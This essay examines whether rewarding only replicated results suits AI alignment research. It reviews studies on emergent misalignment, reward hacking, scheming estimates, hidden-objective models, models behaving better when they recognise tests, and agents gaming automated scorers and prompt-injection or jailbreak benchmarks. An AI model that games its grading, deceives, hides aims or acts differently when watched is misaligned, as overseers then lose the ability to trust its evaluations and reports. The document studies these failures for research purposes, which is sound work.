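|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning run for emergent misalignment | 0.3 to 1.25 | $1 to $4 |
| One fine-tuning attack on a finished *Deep Ignorance* model | 34 | About $100 |
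| Pretraining one filtered and one unfiltered model | 31,264 | About $94,000 |

O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code, so other researchers can test whether those particular models resist tampering for about $100 per attack. Testing whether filtering would protect a newly trained model requires pretraining at least two models, which takes about 900 times as much computing.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested the idea on smaller models, with up to 1 billion parameters. It found that filtering medical text out of the pretraining data was harder to undo than removing medical knowledge after training. If the amount of training text shrinks in proportion to the model, pretraining a pair of 1-billion-parameter models takes about 660 GPU-hours, or $2,000.

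Glarou and Jaggi tested filtering as a comparison because they wanted to show that their own method, which also suppresses the knowledge during pretraining, works better. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the largest model needed over 20 times as much medical text after their method as after filtering alone. Developing a new method can thus lead researchers to test old ones without any replication rule, though usually at a size they can afford.

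In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering removed more of the unwanted ability from the larger ones. These studies support the general idea of filtering training data, but none repeats the *Deep Ignorance* comparison at its original size.

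### Experiments that only the developer can run

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a form of emergent misalignment that could arise in ordinary development. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. Models that learned to do this in programming environments used in Anthropic's own reinforcement learning later misbehaved in unrelated tests.

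In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried to repeat the study. They didn't have the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, or the details of its training and environments, so they used programming problems that a model could cheat on in three ways and four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters.

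In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat anyway. In another version, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats, and left the cheats out of the prompt. The two Olmo models then learned to cheat, while the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Broader misalignment was much less consistent. After document training, the smaller Olmo model had the highest average misalignment score, 12.8 per cent. Most of that came from one test of whether the model would frame a colleague, which it did 65 per cent of the time from one random start and 39 per cent from another. Training on the documents alone increased misalignment in two of the models, whereas Anthropic had found no increase.

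The mixed result could mean that Anthropic's finding is less general than it seemed, or that the open models, the programming problems or the training method differed from Anthropic's in some way that matters. Outsiders can't tell which, because they can't change one of these at a time in Anthropic's system. Under a strict replication rule, someone would still have to judge the replication a success or a failure. If it were judged a failure, Anthropic's researchers would lose credit for a claim about Claude that nobody outside the company had tested.

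Anthropic could grant outside testers access, and a replication rule would give its researchers a reason to ask for it. But the company might well decide that keeping its training methods secret matters more than credit for a paper.

Developers can also build public substitutes. Anthropic had trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released an open version with its training data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). It comes from the same research programme, so it isn't an independent replication, but outsiders can use it to test methods for finding hidden objectives.

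### Checking a large study without repeating it

Outsiders can check part of a large study at almost no cost if its researchers publish enough data. The best example comes from research on training capable models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. They trained over 400 models, the largest with more than 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways.

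Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, checked the third estimate without training any models. The team, from the research group Epoch AI, took a chart from the paper's PDF and used the position and colour of each dot to recover the results of 240 training runs. They then fitted the same equation as Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's error in predicting text, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in its training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The other constants determine how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. According to this equation, the best model size grows in proportion to the computing budget raised to the power β ÷ (α + β).

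The original fit put that power at 0.454, and Besiroglu and colleagues put it at 0.513. For a hundredfold increase in computing budget, the original fit implies a model about 8 times as large, trained on about 12 times as much text, while the new fit implies a model about 11 times as large, trained on about 9 times as much.

For a model trained with as much computing as Chinchilla, the optimal ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter under the original fit and about 20 under the new one. The lower figure agrees with the other two estimates and with the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. They later confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early.

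This check corrected an error in a very expensive study. But it was closer to a reproduction than a replication, since any fault in the original training runs would also have affected the chart. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later concluded that the main advice holds under various changes to the analysis.

If credit required new runs, Hoffmann and colleagues would get none for passing a check like this, even though such checks may be the only independent scrutiny the largest studies get.

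### Why capabilities research depends less on replication

A replication rule would probably affect capabilities research less than alignment research, even though capabilities research also needs large training runs, because capabilities researchers have other sources of credit. Outsiders can test a company's finished model to check its benchmark scores, and customers pay for the model if it does their work better. There are also public contests for smaller advances, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

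Competitors also have reasons to replicate expensive findings about capabilities. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Anil and colleagues (2023) and Bi and colleagues (2024), who also found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at roughly the same rate. Anyone about to pay for a large training run wants to get this right, just as Amgen wanted to know which cancer findings it could rely on.

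Data filtering offers less obvious rewards. If it works, the model's general benchmark scores stay the same, and most customers never notice the missing knowledge. Some leading developers have mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, so they may have tested whether it works. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what they removed or how they judged the results. Even if a company has privately confirmed that filtering works, researchers elsewhere get no credit for that confirmation.

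The difference is one of degree, because alignment research also has benchmarks, and customers value models that follow instructions reliably. But a good score on an alignment benchmark can be hard to trust, because a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than in normal use. METR researchers studied 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the situation looks fake.

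Capability benchmarks can mislead as well. METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. But customers who rely on such changes will usually discover the problem. They are much less likely to discover that a model would help build a weapon if someone tampered with it.

If funders applied the same replication rule to capabilities and alignment research, sales, benchmark scores and competitors' interest would still support large capabilities projects, but alignment researchers would more often have to rely on the credit withheld under the rule.

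### Which experiments would gain and which would lose

Much alignment research is already cheap to replicate. Giving credit for replicated results would favour fine-tuning experiments on open models, studies of behaviour through public interfaces and attacks on models that others have released. It would also give researchers a reason to publish their models and to test claims about a company's model before the company withdraws it.

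Credit for replication would also affect how researchers word their claims. O'Brien and colleagues could earn credit for the claim that their released models resist tampering once those models had been tested with a few attacks, at about $100 each. The claim that filtering training data makes models resistant would need a $94,000 replication, unless the rule accepted smaller models. A developer deciding whether to filter its data needs to know whether the more expensive claim is true.

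Experiments on a company's own training process would fare worst, because outsiders can't repeat them without the company's help. Large pretraining experiments would also fare badly, even when everything about them is public. The studies described here are prominent examples, not a random sample, so they can't show how much of the field would lose out. But they suggest that the rule would draw researchers towards testing how finished models behave and away from finding better ways to train them.

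## Alignment work that has no experiment to repeat

Some alignment research consists of a threat model, a definition, a safety argument or a proof, with no measurement that another team could repeat. The strict rule would give this work no credit unless "replication" meant something other than a new experiment.

A threat model describes how an AI system could come to cause harm. To check one, a second team could start from the same facts and see whether it identifies the same danger, or it could wait for an experiment to become possible. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that more capable models have let researchers test ideas about deceptive alignment (a model behaving well in training to hide other aims) that they could once only discuss. If credit depended on such an experiment, it would come years late and would probably go to the experimenters rather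 than the people who first described the danger.

A definition is judged by its usefulness, since it can't be true or false. Two groups could apply a proposed definition of agency to the same twenty systems and compare their answers. Agreement would show that the definition is clear, but not that it identifies the systems worth worrying about.

A safety argument combines many pieces of evidence into a judgement that a system is safe enough to use. A second assessor can work through the same evidence, but the two assessors may agree only because they share a mistaken assumption.

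Proofs are the easiest kind of non-experimental work to check, but everyone who checks one works from the same text, so checking is closer to reproduction than to replication. A correct proof also covers only the mathematical objects it mentions, so a theorem about idealised agents may not apply to a language model.

### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. They can judge some tasks by whether a number improved, such as how often a model cheats. In what he calls normal science, evaluators have to interpret results, but they can draw on data, further experiments and mathematics. Much alignment research is normal science, including the work on emergent misalignment. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so evaluators can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and futurism. In alignment,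 he includes threat models, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can test yet.

Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, not on the kind of thinking it requires. He doesn't count relativity, which took a large conceptual leap, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

He also thinks people have a poor record of judging conceptual work, since philosophers and political thinkers disagree for generations without settling much. This is one reason for a strict rule, because if bad arguments survive longest where nobody can test them, being slow to reward them makes some sense.

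But alignment needs such arguments. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work could get researchers most of the way to AI agents that match the best human alignment researchers. He still expects that someone would have to combine the results into an accurate assessment of risk, which is partly conceptual work.

### How correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine that step in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They imagine a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to study the next. The programme has to estimate the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

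The reason is that alignment involves many fuzzy tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear evaluation criteria and that people systematically misjudge. (The full term is "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because people can easily judge some tasks without clear criteria, such as spotting a bus in a photograph.) One fuzzy task is deciding what a test on a safe, weak model implies about a dangerous, strong one. Another is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

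They give the example of agents producing ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, treating them as independent makes the model look much safer than it is.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Before any research, the probability that the model is scheming is 50 per cent. If the studies' shared assumption is true, each study gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time when the model is not scheming and 40 per cent of the time when it is. There is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, in which case each study gives a reassuring result 80 per cent of the time whether or not the model is scheming. All ten studies give reassuring results.

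| What the assessor does | Probability that the model is scheming |
|---|---|
| Treats the ten studies as independent | 0.1% |
| Allows for the shared assumption | 9.2% |
| Also has all ten studies replicated, with the same results | 9.1% |
| Instead learns that the assumption is true | 0.1% |
| Instead learns that the assumption is false | 50% |

Ten successful direct replications barely change the answer, because they keep the assumptions of the original study. Examining those assumptions could change it a great deal, but under the strict rule that work might earn no credit, while the ten replications would earn full credit. A study that used a different method would also help, although Nosek and colleagues had good reasons not to accept such studies as substitutes for direct replication.

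Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when agents do the research. Copies of one model have the same training, so they make many of the same mistakes. Developers also train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents can also produce far more papers than anyone can compare.

The argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how strongly errors in alignment papers are correlated. Safety engineers in other fields have methods for mapping dependencies between pieces of evidence. These methods work for known dependencies, such as two papers that use the same technique, but not for shared assumptions that nobody has noticed.

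### Claims that are unsafe to test directly

Science often recovers from shared mistakes through experiment. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. The mistake did little harm in the meantime.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) explains why alignment researchers may not be able to rely on this process. Researchers often have to choose between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict how it affects patients.

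Capabilities researchers can usually get fairly direct, fairly safe feedback from benchmark scores and sales, and they can try again after a failure. The most direct test of a claim that a superintelligent system is aligned would be to release it. If the claim were false, the result could be a catastrophe that left nobody able to correct the mistake.

Expensive experiments become easier to repeat as computing gets cheaper, and a company can grant access to private ones, but nobody should run an unsafe test, however cheap it is. Griffin leaves open how many alignment claims depend on such tests, and thinks much depends on whether researchers can find tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback.

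### Whether the field already favours easy problems

Alignment researchers may drift towards easy work even without a replication rule. Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, that most of them already look for answers where it is easy to look rather than where the answers are likely to be.

Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves to work on governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. His results are small but visible, and their importance is hard to measure, so funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether humanity survives. If this happens often enough, most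 of the field ends up working on easy problems.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. When people glimpse a hard problem and see no way to approach it, he says, they turn back to an easier one and then find reasons for doing so. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and have them form a largely separate community.

He mostly assumes the charge is true, links to other posts for the detailed case, and doesn't count how many researchers it fits. He blames recruitment through university student clubs, but this part of his account is doubtful. A commenter with figures from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, replied that undergraduates made up only about 20 per cent of its recent intakes.

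Leo Gao accepted that much of the work is streetlighting, but not that the whole field has gone astray. Neural networks turned out to be a large part of the answer, although critics had said for years that they learned only the surface patterns of language, so improving them was no progress towards understanding. Wentworth replied that the popularity of poor work is a bigger problem in alignment than the amount of it. Gao answered that popularity had been a bad guide in capabilities research too, where an important paper on scaling laws went almost unnoticed at first.

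Other commenters saw the opposite danger: theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so many are probably working on the wrong ones, and without regular experimental feedback they may continue for years. One commenter pointed to the leading research programmes of 2018, many of which have made little progress since.

A later reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation by tractability. It is hard to fault a researcher for choosing a problem he can make progress on. But tractable work is not always replicable, because someone may make real progress on an argument that leaves a second team no experiment to rerun.

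### What other checks certify

The closest thing to replicating an argument is to give another team the question and the premises but not the conclusion. If the team reaches the same conclusion, the original probably didn't rest on a mistake in reasoning or on persuasive writing, but the premises are still untested.

AI agents could rederive an argument cheaply, but copies of one model may reach the same conclusion because they reason in similar ways. Fujimura's agent, for example, proposed the same satellite dataset in five separate runs. A model's training data may also include the original argument. A fair rederivation would therefore need several differently trained models whose training data predate the argument.

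When an argument survives adversarial critique, this shows only that particular critics found nothing wrong in the time they had. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the critics are at finding errors, which researchers can estimate by planting some. Suppose an argument has an even chance of containing a serious error, and the critics never raise false alarms. If critics who catch 80 per cent of serious errors find nothing, the chance of an error falls to 17 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if they catch only 30 per cent.

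Carlsmith proposes experiments of this kind as a central part of his case that automating empirical research would help with conceptual research. He argues that agents should learn empirical work first, because experiments reveal their mistakes. They could then run huge numbers of experiments on ways of judging arguments, and people could apply the best methods to questions that no experiment can answer.

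For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach those results. They could also ask models to forecast events that happened after their training data ended.

Other teams could repeat all of these experiments, so a replication rule would give credit for better methods of critique but not for the arguments themselves.

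Bowkis and colleagues differ from Carlsmith mainly in being less hopeful about what such methods can achieve. A method that works on questions with known answers may fail on questions without them, and nobody can measure the difference directly. They doubt that structured expert panels would be enough, because experts' judgement is limited too. Debate suits claims that break down into a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines uncertain and correlated judgements. They still recommend similar experiments, including one in which some agents hide errors in a collection of papers and others look for them.

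Machine-checked proofs provide the most certainty but cover the narrowest claims. A program such as Lean can check that a formal statement follows from its axioms, but not that the statement means what people intended.

### Mathematics after checking became cheap

Mathematics in 2026 shows what can happen when this kind of checking becomes easy. AI systems can now translate ordinary proofs into a form that a computer can check, which Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) covered in November. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the computing cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result and reports that 42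 per cent came with a complete Lean certificate.

Most of the 372 results in OpenAI's release are general proofs. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples, or 21 per cent. If easy checking drew AI towards whatever is easiest to check, we might expect mostly counterexamples, because a single one refutes a general statement and is often simpler to check than a long proof.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the streetlight worry, but it doesn't apply well to replication. Once a proof is in Lean, a computer can check a general theorem about as readily as a counterexample, so researchers have little reason to avoid theorems. But the cost of replicating alignment experiments varies by a factor of many thousands.

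Checking is also more uneven when people have to choose which results to formalise. In *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems charts the status of 1,221 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. By 17 October, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 576 of them. Lean versions existed for 70 per cent of the disproofs but only 54 per cent of the proofs. Disproofs may be easier to formalise. The chart also doesn't separate old results from new ones or human work from AI work.

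Mathematicians have complained about a different kind of narrowing. In September, 25 Fields Medal winners signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem was good evidence of new understanding when people had to develop new ideas to do it, but an AI system can now supply the solution without anyone gaining that understanding.

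The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is an extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He announced it in four pages and published a formal proof of 17 million lines (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). Reading the formal proof at one line a second, without stopping, would take more than six months.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising it, and that a flood of unreadable proofs will exhaust the attention this takes. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in one of the *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He points out that standards of proof and understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance,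 runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Neither side measures understanding, so this dispute is also over a fuzzy question.

Credit in mathematics favoured theorems long before AI could prove them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a result of his own that takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminary concepts are right. Finding those concepts was the main work, and he never submitted his paper on the result.

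Stating a claim formally, which has to be done before proving it, would be harder in alignment than in mathematics. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis states. Even so, four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet confirmed that the release's formal statements matched the original problems. Alignment researchers have no agreed formal statement of what it means for a model to be honest. If they got credit for machine-checked theorems, they could pick a convenient definition and prove theorems about it, and the proof checker would accept the results whether or not the definition fitted any real system.

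*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes discounting whatever standard AI tools can reproduce and giving mathematicians credit for choosing the problem, reformulating it or creating new concepts. The same approach in alignment would reward good threat models and definitions. But somebody would have to decide which ones are good, and supporters of a replication rule want it because they don't trust that kind of judgement. Reserving money for conceptual work would require the same judgement from a funder.

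## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

A drift towards cheap claims would do little harm if findings from small models also held for large ones. Researchers could do most of their work on small models, other teams could replicate it within days, and developers could apply the results. Two Anthropic studies provide the most direct evidence on whether such findings hold. In both, AI agents developed alignment methods on small models, and their operators then tried some of those methods elsewhere. The agents' rewards did not depend on replication in either study.

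### A task chosen because a computer can score it

In the first study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model represents people who have to supervise an AI system smarter than they are.

The task is outcome-gradable, meaning that a computer can score the result against a fixed measure:

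performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the weak teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 per cent with correct labels, a student that reaches 75 per cent scores 0.75, because it gains 15 of the 20 points between them. Wen and colleagues note that most alignment research has no such score. They could compute one because they already had the correct answers, which nobody would have for questions that only a superhuman model can answer.

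The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the strong model was much better, the weak one still beat chance, and each training run took less than two hours.

Two of the human authors spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best result was 0.23. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000.

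The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, whereas the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit unlimited attempts to the scorer, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test agents' methods on entirely new data.

### New data and a production model

For that test, they applied two of the agents' methods, which had been used on chat preferences, to mathematics and coding. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged. The best method worked on both new datasets. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which are much less accurate for code.

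Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, combines that estimate with the strong model's own preferences, and trains on the corrected labels. On Sonnet 4, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

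The researchers suspect that they drew out Sonnet's preferences poorly, since they only had it pick one of two answers without reasoning first. The model, the data and the training system all changed at once, so this single attempt can't show that size was the problem. A strict replication rule could still misdirect credit here. The method would earn full credit because outsiders could confirm the 0.78 on two downloadable models at little expense, while the finding that it made no clear difference on Sonnet would earn none because they could not repeat that test.

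Researchers who search for ideas using small models can also miss good ones. Wen and colleagues report that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed because the small models were too weak, and that these approaches might work on more capable models.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested transfer more broadly. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

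The agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions were disqualified.

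For each failure, the agents' top method also improved scores on another benchmark, which the agents had never seen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose one of the leading methods for each failure and used it to train a larger model. The gains on the unseen benchmark persisted in all ten cases.

| Failure | Small model | Larger model | Size ratio | Gap closed on the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | Phi 14B | 4.7 | 41% |
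| Deception | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | 4.5 | 82% |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | Phi 14B | 3.7 | 57% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 2.7 | 40% |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 79% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 26% |
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | 2 | 96% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 39% |
| Social bias | Olmo 7B | Phi 14B | 2 | 60% |
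| Jailbreaks | Phi 3.8B | Olmo 7B | 1.8 | 67% |

This is good evidence for the defence, especially since four of the larger models came from a different developer. But in six cases the larger model was only about twice the size of the small one, and none had more than 14 billion parameters. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks that developers of leading models use.

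Whether the methods transferred depended on how the agents had been scored. One team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, and its best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there. The same method closed only 2 per cent of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark, and on a third it made the model worse, widening the gap by 12 per cent. Three larger teams, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark, had the same problem. If another laboratory repeated any of these experiments on its original benchmark, it would probably confirm the gain, even though the method had not fixed the underlying failure.

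For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was selected from roughly 150 attempts, so its result partly reflects luck. For these reasons, Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

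The study also included experiments that skipped the small models. Twelve agents worked for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter one. Each agent had eight GPUs, so one of these searches could use about 16,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as a pretraining run in *Deep Ignorance*. Both searches reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour they targeted.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the Opus model scored 65 per cent on a simulated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is the study's most relevant result for leading models, but it doesn't show that results from small experiments carry over to large models, because the agent worked on the large model directly. The experiment was also a one-off that no outsider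 can repeat.

### Why the agents converged on a few ideas

Small experiments might make up for their imperfect transfer to large ones if agents used them to try many different approaches. In the April study, agents that chose their own direction soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as training the strong model on its own predictions. When each agent started with a different broad direction, the team's approaches stayed diverse, and the team improved faster and reached a higher score.

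Like the agents that Zhou and colleagues studied, these agents were copies of one model and probably began with the same preferences. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and these leaned towards the same approaches before any agent had shared a result. Once the agents were working, they could also read one another's findings and crowd around a known success, as in the streetlight model.

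In August the agents converged on the methods that dominated the published literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. Reinforcement learning was rare, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner attribute to the limit of one processor and 30 minutes. The small budget therefore affected which kinds of method the agents studied, as well as how many they could try.

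In an August test on jailbreaks, five agents each began with a different human idea, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods, and the team did no better than one without human ideas. The instructions may explain why separate starting points helped in April but not in August, though nobody has tested this. In April, each agent got a broad area to explore, whereas in August it got a complete method that it could abandon if something else worked better.

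A reward scheme can also narrow the ideas that agents propose. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns a model's research ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. They used the scores to train a 30-billion-parameter model to propose better ideas for pretraining a small language model. An idea whose code failed to run received no reward.

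At the start, 51 of 128 proposals were versions of two simple changes: replacing one standard component of the network with another, and averaging copies of the network saved during training. By the end, 119 of 128 were. The average reward rose, but the best result didn't. Si and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas because their code failed more often.

This is the closest experimental parallel to the earlier prediction that an agent trained on replication credit would learn to propose small, safe projects. The agent in the experiment lost its reward because code crashed, not because nobody repeated its work, but in both cases an ambitious idea gets no reward if it is never tested.

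A less direct incentive had a similar effect in Safdar and Saadeldin's (2026) case study, *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*. One agent ran about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition model. It kept each change that improved the current best design and discarded the rest. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of its preference for small steps to this rule, under which a bold change looks like a failure if it needs several adjustments before it improves the design.

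### How well small training runs predict large ones

Capabilities research has more evidence about whether results transfer across scale, because developers routinely use small training runs to plan large ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Such predictions work best for a model's error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow. They often fail when something besides scale also changes, such as the mix of training data.

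How well a small training run predicts a large one can depend on its settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) compared how small and large models rank different collections of training data. With standard learning rates (the size of each adjustment during training), the rankings correlated at less than 0.75. With much smaller learning rates in the small models, the correlation rose above 0.92. A small-model finding about which data are best could therefore fail to hold for large models because of the learning rate, and a replicator who copied that setting would repeat the error.

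Agents' discoveries have had mixed results. Fortune (2026) reports that an agent built by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made a small language model train faster. The same changes sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11 per cent.

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) varied the length of training instead of the size of the model. Their agents wrote training programs and judged them after ten minutes of training. When the team ran six of these programs for an hour, some led the original program for more than 40 minutes, but the original finished ahead. The agents had tuned the learning rate for a short run, so their models had almost stopped learning by halfway through the hour.

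The ideas held up better than the programs. In a new search, an agent picked from the earlier discoveries and adapted them to an hour of training, and the resulting program beat the original. A replication of the ten-minute result would have succeeded without showing that the program needed to be adapted for longer training.

Si and colleagues' results are weaker evidence about scale than they might appear. Besides the training experiment, they ran a search in which models built on their own best earlier ideas. The resulting ideas raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, and cut the time needed to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the researchers tried none of these ideas on larger models, and they warn that the gains may not carry over.

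### Small tests as a filter

König and colleagues point out that small experiments alone can't establish whether their results hold for large models. Somebody has to run some experiments at the larger scale. To see what this means for the defence of the rule, suppose that 5 in every 100 ideas would work on a large model, that testing an idea on a small model takes 10 GPU-hours, and that testing it on the large one takes 1,000 and shows conclusively whether it works there.

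| Small test used as a filter | Ideas left to test at large scale | Of these, ideas that work | GPU-hours per working idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Passes 80% of working ideas and 10% of the others | 13.5 | 4 | 3,625 |
| Passes 30% of both | 30 | 1.5 | 20,667 |

An informative small test cuts the compute needed to find a working idea by more than four-fifths, while an uninformative one is slightly worse than no test. Even with the informative test, large experiments use 93 per cent of the compute. If researchers stopped after the small tests, they would have 13 or 14 ideas with positive results. About 70 per cent of those ideas wouldn't work on the large model, and the researchers couldn't tell which.

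A strict replication rule rewards small tests and gives almost no credit for the large ones that make them useful. Developers who plan to use a method have their own reason to test it first, as Anthropic did with Sonnet. The defence of the rule is therefore strongest for methods that companies want to adopt, and weaker for findings that would cost them money or delay a release.

### Failures that small models may not show

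Experiments on small models can't reveal behaviours that those models don't have. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models score no better than chance until developers train them with a great deal of compute. König and colleagues say that experiments using less than that much compute are by definition useless for studying such abilities.

Emergent misalignment from insecure code may be a case where small experiments can't stand in for large ones. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, only very large open models showed it consistently, so a laboratory that studied only small models might have concluded that the problem was rare.

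Other failures seem to require particular abilities. A model must be able to tell a test from ordinary use to behave well only during tests, and it must be able to keep track of a plan to carry out a long deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They also expect that some failures will be new in leading models, or will have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built a benchmark for them.

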